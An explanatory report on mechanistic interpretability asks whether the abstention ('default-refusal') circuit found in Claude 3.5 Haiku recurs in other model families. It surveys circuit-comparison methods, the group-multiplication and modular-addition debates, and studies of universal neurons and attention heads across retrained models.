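# How to tell whether a circuit is shared across language model families or peculiar to one model

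## What is the default-refusal circuit, and why might it be peculiar to one model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. It examines what information the network's internal parts carry and how those parts affect one another. For large language models, the field has produced detailed accounts of how a particular model recalls a fact, adds two numbers or refuses a request. Most of these accounts cover only one model, and it is usually unknown whether they hold in other model families. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design, training data and usually a tokenizer, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma.

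The default-refusal circuit is this report's name for a mechanism that makes a model decline questions about people it has no record of. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the components that make the model decline are on by default. When a question concerns a subject the model has learned about, other components switch them off and the model answers. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), calls this result counter-intuitive. It is, because a language model first learns by guessing the next word of every text it sees, so one would expect guessing to remain the default.

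### The terms the account needs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, a transformer (the standard design for language models) keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

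Much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, meaning vectors along which one can read a concept or change it. Single neurons make poor units, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that works around this by rewriting the vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

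$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here the $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant, and for any $x$ nearly all the activations $a_j(x)$ are zero. A feature is a dictionary entry whose activity makes sense to a human reader. Researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them. A circuit is a set of connected components, here mostly features, that together carry out a behaviour.

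The same formula shows how to intervene, as Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Raising $a_j$ adds a multiple of $d_j$ to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$, which is called steering. Ablation removes a direction or a component to test whether the behaviour disappears with it. Ferrando and colleagues ablate a direction by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no part of the model can write along that direction. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations without changing them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the standard warning that a probe can succeed on a direction the model never uses.

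Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers with sparse features, 30 million in this case. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder let them draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. The graph's nodes are active features, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributes to the next. They then grouped related features by hand and labeled the groups with names such as "can't answer", which are used below.

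### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Without any chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is obscure or invented, and the model guesses. When a user puts the question in a chat and asks for a one-word answer, the model apologises and replies that it cannot find a record of such a sports figure. The attribution graph for the start of that apology gives roughly this sequence:

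1. Features related to sports push towards the name of a sport. So there is pressure to answer even here.
2. Features that fire on nearly any dialogue between a human and an assistant activate the "can't answer" features. Nothing about Batkin is necessary for this.
3. The tokens of the name, together with a generic feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which add to the activity of "can't answer".
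4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the push towards a sport, and the reply opens with an apology.

When Jordan replaces Batkin in the prompt, the chat format and the word "sport" stay the same. But features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, and these inhibit the "can't answer" group, which becomes weaker or inactive. The model answers "Basketball". An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it omits features that have been fully inhibited. The team had to know from the Batkin prompt which features to look for.

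The circuit also suggests how false answers can arise. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features for declining. On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features was active. Recognizing a name probably suppresses declining even when the model doesn't know the answer, so it produces whatever paper best fits a deep-learning researcher.

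### How well the interventions support it

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model itself. Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, seemingly at random, including chess. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the model said chess "quite consistently", which is a slightly different claim. On the Batson prompt, the same intervention made the model invent an answer, and a stronger intervention had a stronger effect. Inhibiting the known-subject features on the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model refuse.

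Other results are less clear. Inhibiting "known answer" on the Jordan prompt only sometimes produced words that suggest doubt, such as "Hypothetical". Turning up the "unknown name" features on that prompt was not enough to make the model decline. The interventions generally needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

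Some of the support also deserves less weight because their procedure holds activations fixed at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph's direct predictions by construction. The team gives most weight to changes in the model's output, which seems right. By that standard, the best-supported part of the circuit is the suppression of declining by known-subject features, which worked on more than one prompt. The claim that declining is the *default* relies more on the graph itself, where positive connections run directly from the dialogue features to "can't answer".

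The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them, and it leaves "error nodes" wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce the model. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as existence proofs, chosen because the method worked on them.

### Abstention and safety refusal

Despite its name, the default-refusal circuit is a circuit for abstention, which means declining because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. The word "refusal" also covers safety refusal, which means declining because the request is harmful or against policy, and a study of this circuit has to keep the two behaviours apart.

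Papers define abstention and refusal differently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, explicitly including refusals over potential harm. The benchmark *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses an automated judge to look only for admissions of ignorance or high uncertainty and objections to a faulty question. Ferrando and colleagues use "knowledge refusal" for cases where the model cites missing information, and exclude safety concerns. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, likewise treat abstention as a matter of whether the model knows enough to answer, separate from whether a request is harmful.

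Safety refusal and abstention can look identical in a model's output. Claude 3.5 Haiku opens both with "I apologize", so a researcher who counts refusals by their first words will mix them up. Inside this model, abstention is on by default and has to be suppressed, while safety refusal has to be activated. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's response to a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. More generally, they found that features for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" features, which activate refusal.

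In later work on the same model, reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues took 129 two-option questions that the model answered correctly and put a statement of harmful intent before each. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Steering against one feature, active where the model detects harm and offers an alternative, raised accuracy to 93%. The feature interferes with attention to the correct answer, a mechanism very different from the "can't answer" account. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

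The boundary between ignorance and policy blurs in places. The same update describes users who list symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. The model typically sends them to a doctor, at least partly through interactions like those behind the harm cases, so the behaviour probably reflects both ignorance and policy. The distinction still matters for comparisons between models, because evidence about one behaviour does not automatically transfer to the other. For instance, the well-known claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from work on harmful requests.

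### Four explanations for a circuit seen in one model

Lindsey and colleagues leave open how universal their mechanisms are. Studying Claude 3.5 Haiku alone cannot answer this question, because everything that might have produced the circuit is present in that model. Only models that have some of these possible causes but not others can show which ones matter.

Two studies give reasons to doubt that other models refuse by default. Kazei finds that Qwen3-1.7B seems to attempt an answer by default. In a test of 784 questions, all 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. Nguyen and colleagues studied ten models from five families, and describe a push to answer that builds up in earlier layers and a later correction towards abstention that is often too weak. Both studies use different methods from Anthropic's, so the disagreement may be smaller than it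 looks.

Suppose first that the circuit comes from the task. Any model that must answer some factual questions and decline others needs a signal for whether the subject is familiar. Unfamiliar names vastly outnumber famous ones, so arguably the simplest solution is to treat every name as unfamiliar by default and learn the exceptions. If so, the circuit should appear in every family that declines reliably, and again when a developer retrains the same model from a different random start. But the task does not determine which state is the default. A model could just as well answer by default and learn to decline when it detects an unfamiliar name, and it would behave the same way on Batkin and Jordan.

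A second possibility is that the circuit comes from a training practice that developers share. They tend to train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on dialogues, some of which show the assistant declining to answer. The Batkin prompts fit this explanation, since the same model guesses without the chat format and declines with it. Developers other than Anthropic also train models to decline. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the technical report for Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination, and that Meta has documented something similar for Llama 3.1. If this explanation is right, chat models fine-tuned on such refusals should have the circuit, while base models and chat models without that training should lack it.

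But a base model might already contain the half of the circuit that recognizes whether a subject is known. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on Gemma 2's base model to find features for known and unknown subjects, and those features changed refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning may therefore have only connected an existing recognition signal to a new output. In that case, the task or ordinary pretraining would explain the recognition, and custom would explain the default refusal.

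The circuit could also reflect Anthropic's own data. Declining by default is a better rule to learn than answering by default if a large share of the questions in a developer's dialogues are answered with "I don't know", but not if few are. If this explains the circuit, it should recur in other Claude models, and perhaps in models trained on Claude's outputs, while other families should arrange abstention differently. The differences between families should also track differences in their training. Kazei suggests one training difference that might matter. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a stage that found questions the model answered confidently and wrongly, and generated refusals for them. Kazei sees no analogue in the Qwen3 and Gemma reports.

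That seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' reading of the Gemma 2 report, but both can be right because a report can mention refusal data without describing Meta's procedure. More importantly, a developer not mentioning a training stage is poor evidence that the stage did not happen. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune one base model twice, with and without the examples of declining, and look for the circuit in both versions.

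Finally, the circuit may be an artifact of the tool used to find it. Anthropic warns that some of what its method shows may be artifacts. A transcoder has to describe activity in sparse features, which people then sort into groups. This process might make a graded signal of familiarity, spread over many components, look like two opposed groups with a default between them. If so, the same tool should find the circuit in model after model, including models whose behaviour gives no hint of it, while a different tool applied to Claude should find something else. Agreement across families would then be little evidence that the circuit is shared if every team had used the same method.

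The interventions changed the original model's output, which is evidence that the circuit isn't purely an artifact, but some of its details could still be. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei used three methods to find a "refusal direction" and got directions 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing along any of them turned most false answers into the opening words of a refusal. A successful push therefore doesn't show that the direction is part of the mechanism the model normally uses, and this is a particular concern when the push has to be strong.

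Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders cannot run a second tool on it, though they can run Anthropic's tool on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. Running other methods on those models would show how much the findings depend on the tool.

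These explanations can each hold for a different part of the circuit, so another model family may well share only part of it. For example, a model could have features that recognise Michael Jordan and suppress declining, but still answer by default. Whether that model has the same circuit as Claude depends on how "the same" is defined.

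## What does it mean for two models to have the same circuit?

The simplest definition would be that the same components do the same job in both models. It fails because the numbering of components is arbitrary. Take a layer of neurons that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Shuffling the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$ changes nothing in the output:

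$$W_2P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

Training does not favor one ordering of a layer's neurons over another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Even if two models share a design and training data, the first head of layer 3 may function differently in each. Model families also differ in the number and width of their layers, so a neuron in one model may have no counterpart at the same index in the other.

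### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare cells between animals, and they match cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott borrows this approach and proposes five axes along which a finding in one model might carry over to another. Applied to the default-refusal circuit, they would license claims like these, none of which anyone has established:

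| Axis | Example of a claim about the default-refusal circuit |
|---|---|
| Functional | In every model, some features respond to recognised subjects and suppress declining. |
| Developmental | These features start to suppress declining at the same stage of training in every model. |
| Positional | They sit about halfway through the layers of every model. |
| Relational | In every model, features for dialogue activate the features for declining, and features for recognised subjects inhibit them. |
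| Configurational | The direction for a recognised subject and the direction for declining form a similar angle in every model. |

Two models' circuits can match on one axis but not on another. When Trott compared retrained models, heads that attend to the previous token were more consistent in when they emerged than in where. The axes also need different evidence. A claim about how a circuit develops requires snapshots of the model during training, which few developers release.

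Trott regards function as the minimum standard for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and probably the only one strictly necessary. That standard is too low for the default-refusal circuit. The functional claim in the table doesn't specify that the model declines by default, so a model that answers by default could also satisfy it. Only the relational claim, about what activates the features for declining in the first place, rules that model out.

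### Behaviour, information, causal role and algorithm

"Function" is ambiguous, because two models can behave the same way but differ in the information they carry, in what that information causes, or in the algorithm that uses it. To illustrate these differences, suppose we construct several models that receive questions about people, and each declines to answer whenever a score $r$ is positive. Let $n$ be $+1$ if the person's name is common in the training text and $-1$ if rare. Let $f$ be $+1$ if the model has stored the requested fact and $-1$ if it has not.

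Two models can behave the same way but compute different information. Suppose both decline according to $r=-n$, so they give the same response to every question, but one also computes $f$, which nothing else in that model uses. A probe could detect $f$ in that model but not in the other. To show this, the researcher would have to test the probe on well-known people about whom the model lacks the fact. On a test set of famous athletes and invented names, $n$ and $f$ always agree, so a probe that seems to detect $f$ may be detecting $n$.

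Two models can compute the same information but use it differently. Suppose both compute $n$ and $f$, but one declines when it doesn't recognize the name ($r=-n$) and the other declines when it hasn't stored the fact ($r=-f$). Flipping $f$ from $+1$ to $-1$ makes only the second model start to decline. A question about a paper by Andrej Karpathy might distinguish them without any intervention, since a model may recognize his name without having stored his papers. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer to that question instead of declining, which looks more like the model that relies on the name.

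*Same causal role, different algorithm.* This is the pair that matters most for the default-refusal circuit. One model declines by default and the other answers by default:

$$r_{\text{decline by default}} = 1-2\max(0,f)$$

$$r_{\text{answer by default}} = -1+2\max(0,-f)$$

When $f=+1$, both scores are $-1$ and both models answer. When $f=-1$, both scores are $+1$ and both models decline. Steering $f$ between these values has the same effect in both models. But if we ablate the signal, so that $f=0$, the first model declines and the second answers. Researchers who only steered between "known" and "unknown" could conclude that the circuits are identical and miss that only the first model declines by default, the behavior that gives the default-refusal circuit its name.

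The last pair seems to differ in causal role after all, since the models respond differently to ablation. Whether a difference counts as one of causal role or of algorithm depends on which interventions the researcher includes, and researchers who study the same network can disagree about much more than that.

### The dispute over group multiplication

The clearest disagreement of this kind is about networks that multiply elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element. For instance, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form the group $S_5$, where multiplying two reorderings means doing one after the other.

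Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two elements $a$ and $b$ and predict $ab$. They wanted to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Their explanation of the trained networks uses representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices mirrors multiplying elements, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

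$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\right)=\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$$

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest for the identity matrix. So $c=ab$ gets the highest score.

The evidence looked strong. In the main $S_5$ network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the hidden layer's component for the larger representation of $ab$ raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Replacing the relevant neuron activity with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%.

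Chughtai and colleagues then examined two architectures on seven groups and found the same algorithm in every case. But when they trained 50 networks on $S_5$ from different random initializations, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They concluded that the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

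*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup for $S_5$ and the larger group $S_6$ and reported a different algorithm. The algorithm uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, and their cosets, which are copies of a subgroup shifted by some element. For example, all reorderings that send item 1 to position 5 form a coset. In this account, a neuron adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$. In the paper's worked example, each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two sum to zero exactly when $ab$ sends item 1 to position 5. With enough such neurons, the network can identify $ab$ without multiplying any matrices.

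Nearly all the neurons in Stander and colleagues' 128 $S_5$ networks showed some concentration on cosets, and removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. If the coset account is right, flipping the sign of one input's contribution should stop the numbers from cancelling, while flipping both signs should do no harm. Accuracy fell to 0% after the first change and stayed at 100% after the second. They also replaced the activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. This lowered the loss, which makes sense if neurons serve to separate zero from everything else, but which the matrix account gives no obvious reason to expect.

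Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For example, a network that counts the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ also produces scores that correlate with the traces. But Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix lookup or the matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation in which each matrix is $+1$ or $-1$. So some of the dispute is about what the networks contain, and changing the vocabulary won't settle it.

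How we describe circuits affects whether we judge them to be universal. Stander and colleagues found circuits for one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, that concentrated on different irreducible representations in different training runs. The circuits behaved identically, but a researcher would call them different when classifying them by representation and the same when classifying them by subgroup.

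Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts by finding that the representation matrices permute a small set of learned vectors, which explains why the same neurons fit both representations and cosets. Their work also at least partly explains a choice that looked arbitrary in the 2023 results, where networks learned one representation of $S_5$ far more often than another of the same dimension. They calculate that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the other.

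The more complete description fits fewer networks. All the networks examined had both properties that the earlier teams reported, but the new account explained only about half of the 100 trained on $S_5$. Whether those 100 networks "share a circuit" depends on whether sharing requires only the two properties or the full mechanism.

### Similar activity from different parameters

Biologists met this problem before researchers looked for circuits in large language models. Trott cites Prinz and colleagues (2004), who showed that model neural circuits with different parameters can produce similar activity, to illustrate how much mechanisms vary in biological networks. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* explains that modellers can build collections of such circuits by trying many combinations of parameter values and keeping those whose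 activity meets chosen criteria.

More recent simulations of the pyloric circuit, which drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, show how widely a circuit's parameters can vary. In one collection from *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, every circuit's neurons started and stopped firing in the same order, yet seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values. The modellers selected these circuits for their rhythm, so similar activity was expected, but it constrained the parameters surprisingly little. The criterion mattered here too, because a looser definition of the rhythm let in circuits with eight different firing orders.

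Circuits can differ in their parts and still carry out the same mechanism. If this is also true of language models, requiring two families to have equal connection strengths would be too strict a test of whether they share a circuit.

### Separate answers for task, language and model

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026), a study of code models, suggests that "is the circuit shared?" may be several questions. It compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on both Python and Rust, which makes it possible to see which results change with the model and which change with the language.

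For each programming construct, such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote prompts that contained the construct and varied everything else. The set $A$ contains the neurons active on all of these prompts. The set $B$ contains the neurons active on prompts where the keyword appears outside its normal role, such as in a comment. The fraction $|A\setminus B|/|A|$ measures how much of the activity is specific to the construct rather than the keyword.

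The two models had broadly similar rankings of which constructs get the most specific activity. The rank correlation was 0.638 for 58 Python constructs and 0.673 for 57 Rust constructs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the specific activity peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam puts the gap at 12 to 13 layers, although the Rust figures imply nearer 10 or 11. The peaks fall roughly two-thirds of the way through Qwen's 28 layers and one-fifth of the way through DeepSeek's 32, so the difference in depth doesn't explain the gap. Activity also built up differently across the layers. For six simple Python constructs, Qwen had an early spike at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost nothing until layers 10 to 12.

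The average fraction of specific activity also varied separately with programming language. It was 2.9 times as high for Rust constructs as for Python constructs in Qwen, and 2.1 times as high in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes keywords less ambiguous.

Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get dedicated circuitry, and the model determines where and how it operates. A comparison of two models can't establish this as a general rule. The effect attributed to the task could come from anything the two models share, possibly including overlapping training data. The rank correlations don't show that the models process a `for` loop with the same algorithm. Wilam tested the causal role of the neurons only for Qwen on Python, where four of seven constructs passed clearly, two were marginal and one failed.

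Still, the design would suit a study of abstention. A researcher could test each of two model families on two kinds of subject, such as athletes and chemical compounds. Both families might have features that recognise known subjects of either kind, but at different depths and with different defaults. A single similarity score would hide these differences.

### When a description is too loose

One objection is that if the verdict depends on the description, a loose enough description will make every circuit universal. For example, any two models that sometimes decline share "a mechanism for sometimes declining", but we learn nothing about either model from that description.

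Work on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, shows why the objection is serious. Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported two circuits for adding $a$ and $b$ modulo $n$. In both, the network places each number $x$ on a circle at an angle $\theta_x=2\pi kx/n$, for some frequency $k$. The "clock" circuit adds the angles, giving $(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b))$. The "pizza" circuit adds the points themselves, giving $(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates, where "nearby" depends on the frequency, and combining several frequencies singles out the right one. The paper compares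 the two circuits to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

McCracken and colleagues' description is abstract, but it makes a prediction that could have failed, so they have a reply to a critic who says they got rid of the difference by ignoring it. The description predicts that in networks that learn their own input vectors or have more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of $n$. When they varied $n$ over several orders of magnitude, logarithmic curves fit well.

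A difference between two circuits can also disappear because a closer measurement shows it was never there, which is less suspicious than losing it to a looser description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. It grouped the neurons by frequency and analyzed the activity of each group before the activation function. In both networks, over 99% of the variance in a group's activity lay in two dimensions, and the activity formed the same disc, the shape that adding points on a circle produces. So the "clock" network looked like a pizza network too. The agreement did not extend to a network that received its two inputs side by side instead of summed, which formed a torus (the surface of a ring).

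The best reply to the objection is that a description of a shared circuit must make predictions about interventions that could prove false. Stander and colleagues' sign flips meet this standard, but Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network in which the coset explanation could not hold and got results in the same direction. Passing a test is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation also passes. Wu and colleagues instead used their explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 $S_5$ networks. This approach requires a complete mathematical description of the task, which nobody has for questions about people.

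For language models, the most useful interventions are those for which rival descriptions of a circuit predict different results. "Recognising a subject suppresses declining" could describe a model that declines by default or one that answers by default. If the model declines by default, it should still decline when a researcher silences both the known-subject and the unknown-name signals in a chat. If it answers, it doesn't have the default-refusal circuit, however closely its responses to steering match Claude's. The evidence from Claude is also incomplete by this standard, because inhibiting the known-subject features brought back declining on the Karpathy prompt but not reliably on the Jordan one.

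## Do the same neurons and attention heads reappear when a model is retrained?

Before comparing Claude's circuit with anything in Llama or Qwen, it helps to know how much retraining alone changes a model. A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. Changing only the seed produces a model with the same design and training data but different weights. If a neuron doesn't reappear even then, there is little reason to expect it in another family. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied seeds for this reason in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, so agreement between seeds should be a rough upper limit on agreement after larger changes.

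Retraining is expensive, so the evidence comes from small models. The two most relevant sets are replications of OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, which now has ten runs at each of five sizes, differing in random seed and in the order of their training data.

### Matching neurons

Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differ only in seed and looked for neurons that respond to the same text in all of them. Their method has four steps:

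1. Run the same 100 million tokens through every model and record how active each neuron is at each token.
2. Take one neuron in the first model and correlate its activity with that of every neuron in the second. Keep the highest correlation. The search covers the whole model, so the arbitrary numbering of neurons doesn't matter.
3. Multiply the activity in each layer of the second model by a random matrix, which approximately rotates it, and repeat the search over the resulting mixtures of neurons. The best correlation found this way is what to expect if single neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the same layer.
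4. Subtract the second maximum from the first, and average the difference over the other models.

The result is the neuron's excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of the first model and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. As an invented example, suppose there are two other models with three neurons each:

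| | Correlations with neurons | Correlations with mixtures | Difference between the best of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model b | 0.12, 0.81, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.15 | 0.81 − 0.28 = 0.53 |
| Model c | 0.74, 0.09, 0.41 | 0.30, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.74 − 0.30 = 0.44 |

The excess correlation is the average of 0.53 and 0.44, or 0.485. Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this neuron narrowly misses the cutoff. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the threshold.

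In one GPT-2 medium model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3% (the paper also gives 1.23%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is not much larger than GPT-2 small, so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The neurons that did pass tended to match well in every copy. For the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best correlation in the most similar copy exceeded that in the least similar copy by only 0.105 on average. They also looked unusual within their own model. Most of the time they were inactive, but occasionally they fired strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand, wrote several hundred automated tests, and sorted them into families:

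- **Unigram neurons**, the most common family, respond to a particular word or piece of a word. Some respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. There were neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.
- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- **Position neurons** respond to how far into the text a token is.
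- **Syntax neurons** respond to negation, plurals, verb forms and so on.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts.

None of these families concerns whether the model recognises a person, but this is weak evidence that such neurons don't recur. Semantic neurons were the hardest to detect automatically, so the tests probably missed many.

A neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model came closest to a mechanism for uncertainty. Fixing it at higher values spread the model's prediction more evenly over the possible next tokens while mostly preserving their ranking. GPT-2 small had a similar neuron. In some cases, though, raising the neuron's activity made the prediction more certain, so its normal role is unclear.

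Models can also have similar types of neurons at similar depths even when their individual neurons don't match, a similarity that counting matching neurons would miss. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote a related set of tokens became more common after about the halfway point, and neurons that suppress such a set became the more common type near the end. Five Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern.

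### When universal neurons appear, and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search at three points in the training of five GPT-2 small models, using five million tokens. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. Most of the growth therefore happened before the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training.

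Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal later. The figure was above 90% in layers 10 and 11 and lowest in the early-middle layers.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, because Nandan and colleagues score each pair of models separately rather than averaging over the copies. The neuron in the example above would be universal with respect to model b but not model c. The threshold matters even more. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons pass a threshold of 0.4, but only 2.41% pass 0.6.

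Nandan and colleagues tested whether the universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero, which substantially changed the model's predictions and raised its loss. They report that removing all the *non*-universal neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons in the MLP layers contribute almost nothing, which is hard to believe. I would want to see the comparison repeated with equal numbers of neurons from each group, matched for weight size, because universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights.

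Ablating universal neurons in the first layer caused a disproportionate share of the damage. This fits the earlier finding that unigram neurons are mostly in the first two layers. Without them, later layers probably get worse information about which word is at each position, which impairs everything that depends on the word. The ablations give some evidence that universal neurons are important, but not that each belongs to a circuit that recurs in every copy.

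### Matching attention heads

Researchers can define some attention heads by where they attend, which avoids having to search for a match. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. If $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to the token before it, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

A score of 1 means the head always attends entirely to the previous token. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories for nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and at 16 checkpoints during training.

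The timing was very consistent. At every size, the highest score in the model began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. In larger models, it rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The location of the heads varied more. In Pythia-14M, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but their location was otherwise inconsistent.

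Trott also correlated the curves that show how the highest score changed during training. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, even if different mechanisms produced them. The checkpoints are also sparse after step 1,000. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so it remains unknown whether the models use these heads in the same way.

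*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applies a similar test to heads that may help resolve ambiguous words, which is more complicated than looking back one token. It tracks these heads through all 154 training checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds. In the study's main analyses, which cover one Pythia-14M model and one Pythia-410M model, the onset of these heads followed a similar course in both.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested every head, whatever its function. They trained 26 small model designs, most of them 50 times with different seeds, and recorded each head's attention pattern on 100 prompts. They compared patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that are identical up to scale. To measure a head's stability, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy of the model and averaged those similarities.

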